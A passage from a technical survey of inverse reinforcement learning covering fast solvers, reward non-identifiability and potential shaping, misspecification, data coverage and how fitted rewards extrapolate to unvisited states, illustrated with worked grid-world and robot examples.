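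Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, show that IQ-Learn maximises a regularised version of the usual likelihood, with this implied reward in place of a separate one. Without the regularisation, the values cancel along each trajectory, as they did in the derivation of the outer gradient, and the objective becomes Σ βᵗ log π(aₜ|sₜ), which is discounted behaviour cloning.

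The shortcut makes the recovered reward less reliable, though this matters little to someone who only wants the policy. Suppose that Q for some move in the grid world is −2 and that the next square has a soft value of −1. If the move always succeeds, the implied reward is −2 + 0.9 = −1.1. If the wheels slip one time in ten and leave the robot on a square with a soft value of −1.5, the same Q implies a reward of −1.055. Recovering the reward therefore requires knowing the dynamics, and any error in the dynamics or in Q carries over into the reward. With β = 0.99, values can be a hundred times as large as rewards, so a 1% error in Q can be as large as the reward itself.

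### Planning a few steps ahead

A learner can also make the inner problem smaller by planning only K steps ahead, as in *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gao and Hsu, 2022). At each point of a simulated run, the learner samples many control sequences of length K and averages them into a plan, giving low-cost sequences exponentially more weight. It compares the resulting states with the expert's next K states and updates the cost function (a reward with the sign reversed). It then carries out the first control of the plan and starts again from the new state. This requires a simulator that can restart from any state the run reaches.

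Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how quickly small local errors build up. If the learner's distribution over K-step sequences is within ε of the expert's at every time step, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, then their distributions of visited states differ by less than T√(ε/2) over a task of T steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound grows in proportion to T, whereas the standard one for behaviour cloning grows with T². But in a task of 1,000 steps, as in four of the paper's six benchmarks, the bound is below 1, and therefore informative, only if ε is below 0.000002.

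Short plans also change what the fitted reward represents. When a grid robot plans only two moves ahead, the charger is out of range from the start. To reproduce the expert's route, the fitted reward must therefore reward the squares along the way for their own sake, so it mixes the expert's goal with how to reach it.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a route-finding system that avoids solving the inner problem in full by using a fast planner for all but the first H steps of each trip. Its states are 200 million road segments, and every destination defines a slightly different decision problem. For each trip, the fast planner, Dijkstra's algorithm, computes the reward of the best route to the destination from every segment. The learner then applies H rounds of the soft Bellman update to those values. The resulting policy chooses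 randomly, in the soft-optimal way, for H steps and then follows the single best route. The method is equivalent to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning when H is unlimited, and to an older method that uses only best routes when H = 0.

The setting H = 10 was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than the standard maximum-entropy algorithm. Merging and splitting nodes of the road graph sped up training by a further factor of 2.7. The researchers also divided the world into regions and gave each its own reward model. The final run still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

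Worldwide, the share of recommended driving routes that exactly matched the driver's own rose from 42.8%, for travel time plus hand-tuned penalties, to 49.6%. In relative terms this is the 16% improvement mentioned earlier; the 24% was for mopeds and scooters in the test cities. Little of the gain came from the new inner solver. The table gives the share of exact matches for driving in nine test cities:

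| Inner solver | Linear reward | Neural network plus a parameter for every edge of the road graph |
|---|---|---|
| Best route only (H = 0) | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| One soft step (H = 1) | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Full maximum entropy | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Receding horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The larger reward model adds between 4.4 and 4.9 points in every row. Moving from full maximum entropy to the receding horizon adds 0.2 or 0.3 points, but the main benefit of the shorter horizon was speed. The paper used a significance threshold of p < 0.122, which is looser than the customary 0.05.

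The system also shows a practical advantage of learning a reward instead of a policy. Google can compute each edge's reward once, store it and answer each request with a fast graph search, whereas a learned policy would have to run at every step of every requested route.

### Guarantees of steady progress

The single-loop theorem bounds only an average over many rounds, so individual reward updates can still make the fit worse. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues hold the old policy fixed and compute how far the expert's return under a new reward exceeds that policy's return. This estimate matches the likelihood to first order but overestimates it, because the old policy is not the best response to the new reward. They prove that the overestimate is at most a constant C times the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. A learner that maximises the estimate minus this bound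 never lowers the likelihood, provided it solves the inner problem exactly after each update.

With the published constant C, however, the guarantee is useless because the best update is to leave the reward unchanged. For the grid world, with up to four actions, β = 0.9 and rewards between −5 and 5, C is about 940,000. If no reward changes by more than ε, the estimate can rise by at most 2ε/(1 − β) = 20ε, because the discounted visits of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − β) in total. The penalty outweighs any possible gain, and this holds for every discount factor and number of actions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that C is often too large and makes the updates too small.

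The practical algorithm, Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization (PIRO), replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed more than a target amount and falls when it has changed less. It also runs several rounds of soft actor-critic between reward updates instead of solving the inner problem exactly. PIRO has no proof of steady improvement, but it had the highest score on eight of nine simulated robot tasks in a comparison with up to twelve other methods. An iteration took 96 to 178 seconds, about the same as for the single-loop algorithm (93 to 166) and far longer than for GAIL (3 to 14).

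Diwan and colleagues keep the policy exactly optimal without solving the inner problem in full. In the example with one state and two actions, suppose both actions have reward 0, so the policy chooses each half the time. The learner now proposes a reward of 1.2 for action A. The soft-optimal policy for that reward would choose A with probability 0.77. The learner instead stays near the old policy by subtracting a penalty, η times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new policy from the old one. With η = 2, the new policy chooses A with probability 0.60. This policy is soft-optimal for a reward of 0.4, so the learner records 0.4 as the new reward instead of 1.2.

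In general, a policy found this way for a reward step of size ε is soft-optimal for a step of size ε/(1 + η) in the same direction. In problems with several decisions, the reward gains an extra term, but this term cancels along each trajectory and doesn't affect the policy. The learner therefore always has a policy that is soft-optimal for its matching reward, although it only searches locally. Diwan and colleagues also prove that their reward updates never point against the gradient of the dual objective, so small enough steps improve the fit.

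In practice, Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning uses a discriminator to estimate the direction of each reward update, and according to the paper, the guarantees do not carry over perfectly. On eight simulated robot tasks it reached an average score of 0.788, where 1 is the expert's level, against 0.330 for GAIL and 0.169 for AIRL. A variant that follows the theory more closely reached 0.629. GAIL still did poorly when it used the same mechanism for limiting policy changes, which suggests that correcting the reward accounts for much of the improvement. On the four-legged robot, a million simulated steps took 71 to 82 seconds, compared with 51 for GAIL.

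Each learned reward was also frozen and used to train a new policy from scratch in the same environment. On the four-legged robot, the new policy trained on the trust-region reward scored 0.63, down from 0.91 during the original training. With AIRL's reward, the score fell from 0.59 to 0.10. The trust-region reward therefore works much better on its own, but some of the original performance still depended on training the policy and reward together.

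These guarantees concern the likelihood and its dual. For other smooth outer objectives, the algorithm of Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues estimates the extra gradient term by training two policies side by side. One maximises the current reward, and the other maximises the reward minus a small multiple w of the outer loss. The difference between their average reward gradients, divided by w, gives this estimate without second derivatives. The algorithm updates the value estimates and policies in larger steps than the reward, and it shrinks both w and the entropy bonus over time.

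The algorithm's smallest expected squared gradient after k iterations is provably of order k^(−1/10), ignoring logarithmic factors, or k^(−1/3) if the entropy bonus stays fixed. Cutting the bound by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many iterations in the first case and a thousand times as many in the second. Each iteration uses only two sampled transitions, so these rates are not directly comparable with the K^(−1/2) result, which assumes an exact evaluation of the policy in every round. The proof also requires starting states that cover the whole state space. In two tests that did not involve learning from demonstrations, the algorithm used its samples more efficiently than a nested-loop version of itself in a ten-by-ten grid, and did better than the alternatives in training a small language model to write cheerful tweets.

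### What a perfect solver would not fix

A learner that could instantly compute the exact soft-optimal policy for any reward, and always find the best-fitting reward, would avoid GAIL's swings, the single-loop method's lag, and the errors in IQ-Learn's Q. It would also never get stuck at a poor local optimum of a neural-network reward. Better algorithms can reduce all of these problems, and the recent results suggest there was a lot of room for improvement.

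Some failures that look like optimisation problems come from the model. Barnes and colleagues saw sudden jumps in the training loss of the maximum-entropy method when rewards came close to zero. Their model has no discounting, and its soft value adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes to the destination, including routes with loops. If every junction offers two ways to continue and each step has a reward of −c, the number of routes of length n grows roughly like 2ⁿ, while the weight of each shrinks like e^(−cn). The sum is infinite when c is below log 2, or about 0.69. The inner problem then has no solution, so the problem itself has to be changed, for example by using a finite horizon.

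Exact planning also cannot help if the expert doesn't plan the way the model assumes. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the receding horizon was slightly more accurate because people weigh many routes nearby but rely on approximations further ahead. If so, solving the full maximum-entropy problem exactly describes drivers less accurately, though the difference in their data is small.

The learned rewards also reflect errors in the data. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave the gated segment a large positive reward. This improves the recommended routes, but the reward compensates for the map error and isn't evidence that drivers prefer gated roads.

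Even with a correct model and clean data, the best-fitting reward may not be unique. In a small grid world where Diwan and colleagues could calculate every quantity exactly, their algorithm recovered the expert's policy exactly, but it recovered the reward only up to changes that leave that policy optimal.

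## Why do many rewards explain the same behaviour, even with unlimited data?

If a learner could watch the expert for ever in every state, it could recover the policy exactly by counting the expert's actions, and the dynamics by counting what followed each action. Cao and colleagues use this idealised case to separate estimating the policy from inferring a reward from it. Even when the policy is known exactly, the reward is not uniquely determined.

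The simplest example is a reward that is the same for every action in every state. Every policy then collects the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. A reward of 1 for whatever the expert does and 0 for anything else also makes the expert optimal, but we can't learn from it why the expert acts that way.

A constant reward no longer explains every behaviour if the expert is soft-optimal. The expert then has only the entropy bonus to pursue, so if every state offers the same number of actions, it chooses among them uniformly at random. Any other behaviour rules the constant reward out. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) complain in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the example has given people the wrong impression that a reward can never be identified. But even with the entropy bonus, there is still a large family of rewards that cannot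 be told apart with any amount of data.

### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described this family in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + βΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The agent gains the discounted potential of each state it enters and loses the potential of each state it leaves. Over a whole run, the gain from entering a state cancels the loss from leaving it, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. This changes every policy's value from s₀ by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

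For example, a robot lives in a flat with a hall, a kitchen and a charger. It can go from the hall to the charger directly, over a thick carpet, or through the kitchen. From the kitchen it can also turn back. With β = 0.9 and potentials of 2 for the hall, 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the charger, the rewards are:

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hall to kitchen | −1 | 6 |
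| Hall to charger, over the carpet | −4 | −6 |
| Kitchen to charger | −1 | −11 |
| Kitchen to hall | −1 | −9.2 |
| Stay at charger | 0 | 0 |

The first shaped reward is −1 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 6. From the hall, the route through the kitchen has a value of −1.9 under the original reward and 6 − 0.9 × 11 = −3.9 under the shaped one. The carpet route's value falls from −4 to −6. Shaping therefore lowers both values by 2, which is the hall's potential.

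With λ = 1, the soft-optimal policy is identical for both columns, even though the shaped rewards, read alone, seem to strongly encourage entering the kitchen and discourage leaving it. The robot goes from the hall to the kitchen with probability 0.91, and from the kitchen to the charger with probability 0.81. As *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, the policy depends only on the differences between the Q values of actions in the same state, and shaping lowers all the Q values in state s by the same amount, Φ(s).

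Adding a constant c to every reward is also potential shaping, with Φ = −c/(1 − β) in every state. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of travel behaviour, warns that this is harmless only if the length of an episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. In the flat, an extra 2 per action doesn't change the robot's best behaviour, because the robot also collects it forever at the charger. If the run ended when the robot reached the charger, it would do better to walk between the hall and the kitchen indefinitely, earning 1 per move.

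### One free number for each state

Cao and colleagues proved that, for a soft-optimal expert, this is the whole of the ambiguity. Take the expert's policy π, which gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward then has π as its soft-optimal policy and v as its soft value:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′).

The formula is the softmax policy rearranged, since λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Observing the policy fixes the first term, but v can be any function. Setting v to zero gives λ log π, the reward that reproduces the expert without any planning. Any two rewards compatible with the policy differ by potential shaping. The economists Magnac and Thesmar reached a similar result in 2002. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the result to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also vary freely on any set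 that the policy visits with probability zero.

Counting gives the same answer. The flat has five rewards, and the policy gives two independent probabilities, one in the hall and one in the kitchen. That leaves three unknowns, one per state. In the earlier grid world, 33 rewards minus 24 independent probabilities leaves nine unknowns.

This ambiguity does little harm as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, positive scaling, and changes that preserve each action's expected reward. So if the expert is soft-optimal, every compatible reward is as good as the original for choosing a policy in the environment of the demonstrations.

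More rewards fit the behaviour of an expert that never makes mistakes than that of one that sometimes does. Suppose the other rewards in the flat are known. If the robot always goes through the kitchen, the learner can infer only that the carpet's reward is below −1.9. A soft-optimal robot takes the carpet 9% of the time, from which the learner can infer that the gap between the two Q values is about 2.29. It can do this because it knows exactly how the robot's mistakes arise.

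### Narrowing the reward down to a constant

Compatible rewards make different predictions when circumstances change. If the robot became impatient and its discount factor fell to 0.5, it would still go from the kitchen to the charger with probability 0.65 under the original reward. Under the shaped reward, the probability would be 0.06, because the potentials no longer cancel. Watching a second, impatient robot with the same reward as the first would therefore show that the shaped reward is wrong.

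Cao and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Two soft-optimal experts share a reward but have different discount factors or different dynamics. Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the two decision problems are "value-distinguishing", which means that the equations

w(s) − β Σ p(s′|s,a) w(s′) = w̃(s) − β̃ Σ p̃(s′|s,a) w̃(s′), for all s and a,

hold only when w or w̃ is constant. Here β̃ and p̃ belong to the second problem. In words, no change to the reward, apart from adding a constant, may count as potential shaping in both problems at once. There is one equation per state-action pair and there are two unknowns per state, so the condition usually holds if different actions lead to sufficiently different places.

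In the flat, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough. They would not be enough if the robot could never return to the hall, because adding 5 to both of the hall's rewards would then change none of its choices, whatever the discount factor. Two nearly equal discount factors may satisfy the condition, but they make the equations almost redundant, so small errors in the estimated policies cause large errors in the reward. We must also know that the two experts want the same thing, which is harder in practice.

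A fixed deadline can serve the same purpose as the second expert. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues study runs that end at step T, with deterministic dynamics and a reward that does not change over time. In these runs, shaping adds a term βᵀΦ(s_T) to the total reward, which depends on the final state and so affects the expert's last choices. They prove that the policy determines the total reward of every trajectory from a given start, up to a constant.

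Recovering individual rewards from totals requires a further condition. If every state-action pair can eventually lead to every other, a long enough horizon identifies the individual rewards if and only if no whole number above 1 divides the lengths of all possible loops. A robot that must alternate between the black and white squares of a chessboard doesn't meet this condition, because all its loops have even length. Without discounting, adding 1 to the reward for every action on black squares and subtracting 1 on white ones changes the total reward by the same amount for all runs of the same length from the same start. Adding a single action that lets the robot stay put satisfies the condition, because it creates a loop of length 1. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues therefore advise letting a mouse stand still in a maze if a neuroscientist wants to infer what it values.

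A deadline may not be enough to identify the reward when transitions are random. If every action leads to a state drawn uniformly at random, an agent behaves the same way whether or not one of the states carries a bonus of 10. Cao and colleagues show that the deadline still works with random dynamics if each state also offers at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

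Another way to get a unique answer is to assume that the reward depends only on the state, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning can do. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the condition for uniqueness: a shaping term can be the same for all actions in a state only if its potential is constant. The flat meets this condition, and the only state-based reward that fits the robot's policy, up to a constant, is −4 in the hall, 2.33 in the kitchen and 0 at the charger. This reward is wrong, because the robot's true reward penalises the carpet and gives no bonus for being in the kitchen. More demonstrations in the same flat would not reveal the error, because the wrong reward reproduces the policy perfectly.

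### Keeping all the candidates

Some researchers use a convention to choose one of the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, chooses by least squares. This gives the learner a definite target to estimate, but the expert's own reward may be a different one.

The alternative is to keep every candidate. The feasible reward set is the set of all reward functions under which the expert's policy is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define it through occupancy measures. A reward r belongs to the set if

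Σ r(s,a) d_E(s,a) ≥ Σ r(s,a) d(s,a)

for the expert's occupancy measure d_E and every occupancy measure d that some policy can achieve. They also require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1, because otherwise doubling a reward would give a new candidate.

The reward belongs to the set if there is a function v such that v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + β Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) for every state and action, and the expert's expected return equals the average of v over starting states. The inequalities make v at least as large as the return any policy can achieve, and the equality means that the expert achieves it, so there is no need to check every policy. All these conditions are linear, so a standard linear program can search the set.

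A conclusion that holds for every reward in the feasible set does not depend on which one is chosen. But the set always includes the constant reward, under which every policy is optimal, so anyone who wants to train a policy still has to choose a reward from the set. Estimating the set also takes more data as the number of states grows, which analyses that assume the expert's policy is known leave out.

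### When the assumed link is wrong

Every result so far assumes that the learner knows how the expert's behaviour follows from its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) treats errors in this assumption, called misspecification, as a separate problem from ambiguity. Ambiguity leaves the true reward among the candidates, whereas misspecification may lead the learner to rule it out, and unlimited data will not correct this error.

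One common cause is that the expert knew something the recording omits. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) considers settings such as healthcare, where a decision that was sensible given what the clinician saw can look like a mistake in the data. In the flat, suppose someone shuts the kitchen door half the time, and the robot crosses the carpet when the door is shut. If the recordings leave out the door, the robot seems to choose each route half the time, and the learner infers that there is no penalty for crossing the carpet. The paper's method looks for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the expert's actions optimal, to gauge how much information might be missing.

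Experts may also still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that even the earlier work that modelled people's mistakes assumed their policy stayed fixed over time.

The learner may see no sign of these problems in how well the model fits. Cao and colleagues proved that every fixed policy that gives each action a positive probability is soft-optimal for some reward. If any reward is allowed, the model therefore fits such an expert perfectly, whatever motivates the expert. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the related point that a wrong model still implies a well-defined reward, but that reward need not be the agent's own.

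Without further assumptions, we cannot learn both an agent's reward and how the agent acts on it from the same demonstrations. For example, a robot that maximises r behaves exactly like one that minimises −r. Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to recover both.

Skalse and Abate's 2022 paper works out which errors the standard models tolerate when data are unlimited:

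- If the learner assumes an optimal expert, no error is safe.
- If the learner assumes a softmax of the ordinary optimal Q values, known as Boltzmann rationality, the learned reward has the right optimal policies as long as the expert gives every action a positive probability and the best actions the highest. The full ranking of policies is right only if the error is confined to the amount of randomness.
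- If the learner assumes a soft-optimal expert, the ranking is again right only if the error is confined to the size of the entropy bonus.

Getting the entropy bonus wrong is harmless because the mistake only rescales the reward, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also points out.

In 2022 Skalse and Abate showed that any error in the assumed discount factor or dynamics removes the guarantee of learning a reward with the right optimal policies. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that even a small error can do a great deal of damage, although they had presumed in 2022 that it would do little. They measured the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. If the assumed discount factor or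 dynamics are even slightly wrong, the learned reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, and two rewards that far apart are almost unrelated.

Potential shaping is the cause. Suppose the robot's discount factor is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. If a reward includes a potential of 1,000 for the kitchen, the potential cancels out under 0.89, so the learner cannot rule out that reward. Under 0.9 it does not fully cancel, and each visit to the kitchen carries a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. A robot trained on this reward with the correct discount factor would take the carpet instead.

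This worst case needs a potential hundreds of times larger than the real rewards. A learner that prefers small rewards would avoid it unless the true reward happened to have that form. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the class of rewards might remove such cases, provided the true reward stays in the class. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee but do not measure how large the error usually is.

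They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can lead to very wrong rewards in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward. With one state and two actions, a reward of 0.01 for action A gives it a probability of 50.25%, and a reward of −0.01 gives it a probability of 49.75%. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the inferred preference. The distance measure ignores scale, so this reversal is the largest possible error, although the wrong choice would reduce the expert's reward by only 0.01.

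### Demonstrators who are all imperfect

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues do not assume any particular pattern of mistakes. They use several suboptimal demonstrators, each with a declared bound ε on how far its return falls short of the best possible, and keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its bound.

Adding a demonstrator can never enlarge this set. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends a share α of its discounted time on state-action pairs that no other demonstrator visited, and its bound is below α divided by the number of pairs already visited. This condition is strict. With 50 pairs already visited and α = 0.2, the bound must be below 0.004 when all the rewards sum to 1. The paper also gives the exact condition, which is weaker.

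The paper measures success by the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any surviving reward. This shortfall is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the demonstrators' declared bounds are small. It can also be small when every demonstrator is poor. For each reward that would make the optimal policy look bad, at least one demonstrator must then do well enough in reality for its declared bound to be smaller than its shortfall under that reward. This requires the bounds to be nearly exact.

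The main test used a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcut portals, and each demonstrator knew about only one of them. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method fitted to the pooled data, the shortfall fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever the demonstrators do often, including their detours.

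A constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, since every policy is optimal under it. To avoid selecting such a reward, the method chooses, from the surviving rewards, the one that most separates the demonstrators from a deliberately poor baseline policy. A second experiment also used a more informative measure, how often a model ranked a correct response above a nearly correct one. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools and made dummy calls to the others, and the researchers trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to judge responses. It ranked the correct response higher 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. A constant reward would score 50%, and the maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3%.

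Instead of modelling the expert's mistakes, the method requires someone to supply a bound on the total reward those mistakes lose. If the bound is too small, the set may exclude the true reward, and if it is too large, the demonstrations rule out very few rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with generous bounds and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but they have no principled way to set them.

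## What do demonstrations reveal about states the expert never visits?

Even the expert's full policy doesn't uniquely determine the reward, and real demonstrations don't cover every state. An expert who always takes the sensible route through a building provides no data about the rest of it, however many demonstrations are recorded. The learner therefore has no data on what the expert would do in the unvisited states, so many more rewards fit the demonstrations than would fit the full policy.

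### Three kinds of coverage

How much the missing states matter depends on what else the learner knows about them. Researchers use the word "coverage" for three different things:

- Expert coverage means the states and actions in the demonstrations. Only this data shows what the expert chooses.
- Transition coverage means the states and actions in any additional data about the environment, such as the logs of an older controller. This data shows where actions lead, but not whether the expert would want to go there.
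- Feature coverage applies when the reward depends on features, such as the type of floor. In the words of *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed datasets, good data "covers all directions in feature space". A small number of states may be enough for this.

The usual measure for states and actions is the coverage coefficient, also known as the concentrability coefficient. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, define it as the largest ratio between how often a policy visits a state-action pair and how often the data contain it. If the data are the demonstrations, the coefficient of a policy π is

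C(π) = max over (s,a) of d_π(s,a) / d_E(s,a),

where d_π and d_E are the occupancy measures of π and the expert. Zero divided by zero counts as zero, and a positive number divided by zero counts as infinite. The coefficient limits how much worse an error can get under a different policy. If a learned reward is wrong by 0.1 on average over the expert's visits, it is wrong by at most 0.1 × C(π) on average over the visits of π.

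Covering every possible policy takes a lot of data in a large state space. *A Tutorial* gives the example of Go, where almost every pair of position and move can occur under some policy. Data spread evenly over all N pairs would leave no gaps, but a policy that spends all its time on one pair would still have a coefficient of N.

### A corridor and a side room

Suppose a building has 100 squares. Ten form a corridor, numbered 1 to 10, with a charger at square 10. The other 90 form a side room, nine squares wide and ten deep. Its only door leads from square 5 to the middle of the room's nearest row. Every action has a reward of −1, except staying at the charger, which has a reward of 0, and β = 0.9. The expert starts at square 1, walks to the charger and never enters the room.

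A robot that starts at square 6 and walks right reaches each square five steps earlier than the expert, so its coverage coefficient is 1/0.9⁵, or about 1.69. A policy that enters the room even once in a million runs has an infinite coefficient.

Now suppose the learner knows the layout of the building and all the rewards in the corridor, including the cost of 1 for stepping through the door. What can it infer about the room? At square 5, the expert could have gone through the door instead of on to square 6. Both moves cost 1, so an optimal expert goes on only if

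V(entrance) ≤ V(square 6) = −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439,

where V(entrance) is the best total that the robot can earn from the room's first square onwards. The demonstrations provide this one inequality about 90 squares. At least three very different rooms satisfy it:

| Rewards in the room | V(entrance) | Best behaviour for a robot that starts in the middle of the far row |
|---|---|---|
| Every action costs 1 | −4.69 | Walk straight out to the charger, in 15 moves |
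| The same, but any action in one square costs 100 | −4.69 | Walk round that square, in 17 moves |
| Every action costs 1, but the robot's starting square has a second charger that pays 0.5 per step | −4.19 | Stay there |

The dangerous square is in the fifth row from the door, directly between the robot and the exit. It doesn't change the value of the entrance, because a robot at the entrance would leave at once either way. The second charger raises the value of the entrance, but it is too far from the corridor to be worth the walk. The expert would behave the same way in all three buildings, so no number of extra recordings would help the learner tell them apart.

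The choice of reward matters once the robot starts inside the room. If the chosen reward leaves out a dangerous square that exists, the robot walks straight through it and loses about 58 more than it would by going round. If the reward includes a dangerous square that doesn't exist, the robot loses only 0.39 by taking the detour.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) notes that rewards which fit the demonstrations equally well can have different optimal policies in a new environment. One response it describes is to choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss over all compatible rewards. With only the first two rooms as candidates, that policy takes the detour. But if any of the 90 squares could be the dangerous one, every way out might lead through it, so minimizing the worst-case loss gives little guidance. Averaging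 the candidates doesn't help much either, because if each square is equally likely to be the dangerous one, the average cost is 2.1 per action everywhere in the room and the robot walks straight out.

The three rewards are equally good for a robot that starts at square 1 of the same building. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) bases its definition of a compatible reward on this observation. Earlier work required a compatible reward to make the expert's policy optimal in every state, including states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert earns the highest possible return from its usual starting states. They prove that this holds exactly when no departure from the expert's actions in the states it visits yields a higher return, however the agent behaves afterwards. It doesn't matter which actions the reward makes optimal in the other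 states.

### What transition data add

In the corridor example, the learner knew where the door led. A learner with only the demonstrations doesn't, because nobody in the recordings opens the door. Lazzati and colleagues prove that such a learner can't recover the set of compatible rewards, even from infinitely many demonstrations. It can still find the rewards that are compatible whatever the unseen actions do, and the rewards that are compatible for at least one possibility of what they do. The true set contains the first of these sets and is contained in the second.

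In every state the expert visits, the rewards that are certain to be compatible must give the expert's action at least as high an immediate reward as any other action. The demonstrations cannot rule out that an unseen action leads to the same place as the expert's action. If it does, the two actions have the same future, so the immediate reward alone decides between them. Such a reward cannot describe an expert who gives up something now for a larger benefit later. Under the heading "A Bitter Lesson", the authors conclude that this restriction brings inverse reinforcement learning closer to behaviour cloning.

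Even the true reward in the corridor example fails the test, because the learner can't rule out that the door opens directly onto the charger. If it did, an expert who loses 1 point of reward per move should have used it. A reward given only for copying the expert's recorded actions always passes. Under that reward, a robot in the room would walk straight back to the corridor, through the dangerous square if there is one.

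Transition data on the unseen actions relax this restriction. If the data show that another action leads somewhere different from the expert's, the learner can find a compatible reward function that gives that action a higher immediate reward. The data still don't identify which compatible reward function is the expert's. For example, a cleaning robot's logs could show that the side room is a dead end, which rules out the door leading to the charger, but not how much the expert would mind the square in the fifth row.

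### What fitting does in unvisited states

A fitting algorithm has to give the room some reward anyway. If each state-action pair has its own reward parameter, the outer gradient is proportional to d_E − d_π. In the room d_E is zero, so the gradient is never positive, and each visit by the learner lowers the reward whatever the room contains.

The single-loop algorithm in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* shows the effect clearly because it compares one expert trajectory with one learner trajectory at a time. Suppose the learner walks from square 1 to the door, enters the room at time step 5 and continues straight ahead, reaching the fifth row at step 9. With a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the reward for its action at the entrance falls by 0.1 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.059, and the reward for its action in the fifth row falls by about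 0.039. If the learner reaches the back wall, the reward there falls by 0.023, even if that square has a second charger.

As the learner learns to avoid the room, the updates become rarer and smaller. A square it never reached keeps its initial reward, or drifts towards zero if the algorithm penalises large rewards. The fitted rewards in the room therefore depend on where the learner happened to go during training. The only real information they contain is that entering from the corridor should not be worthwhile, and the algorithm mostly records this in the squares near the door. Low rewards there can discourage a robot that starts at the back of the room from leaving.

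In large problems, one neural network computes the reward for every state, so adjusting the network to fit the demonstrations in the corridor also changes the reward in the room. The reward in the room is an extrapolation that depends on how similar the room's inputs are to the corridor's and on the network's architecture and starting weights.

Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, saw both effects in a driving system. They had 25,000 demonstrations by 13 drivers in central Milton Keynes, England. Their network converts a laser scan of the surroundings into a map of driving costs. Where neither the drivers nor the planning algorithm went, the network received no training signal, and the cost maps contained noise and imaginary obstacles. Extrapolation was especially difficult because distant objects return fewer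 laser points, so the same kind of place looks different from further away.

All of the maps learned by Wulfmeier and colleagues also showed additional obstacles from about 13 metres ahead of the vehicle, which was the length of the demonstration trajectories. The planner sometimes went beyond that distance, where there were no demonstrations, so training marked the distant ground as impassable. Wulfmeier and colleagues treat this as a way of setting how far to trust the sensors, which is reasonable for a slow vehicle that keeps replanning, but these obstacles are not evidence of whether the ground is passable.

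To reduce the noise, they first trained the network on a hand-written cost map, which gives every location a value, and then refined it on the demonstrations. The average distance between predicted and real trajectories fell from 0.218 to 0.182, compared with 0.286 for the hand-written map alone. The refined network also correctly treated slopes as passable and stairs as impassable, although the hand-written rules could get both wrong. The extra obstacles at 13 metres remained. The improvement came partly from the hand-written description of what an obstacle looks like, which was not in the demonstrations.

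### The *BC-IRL* experiments

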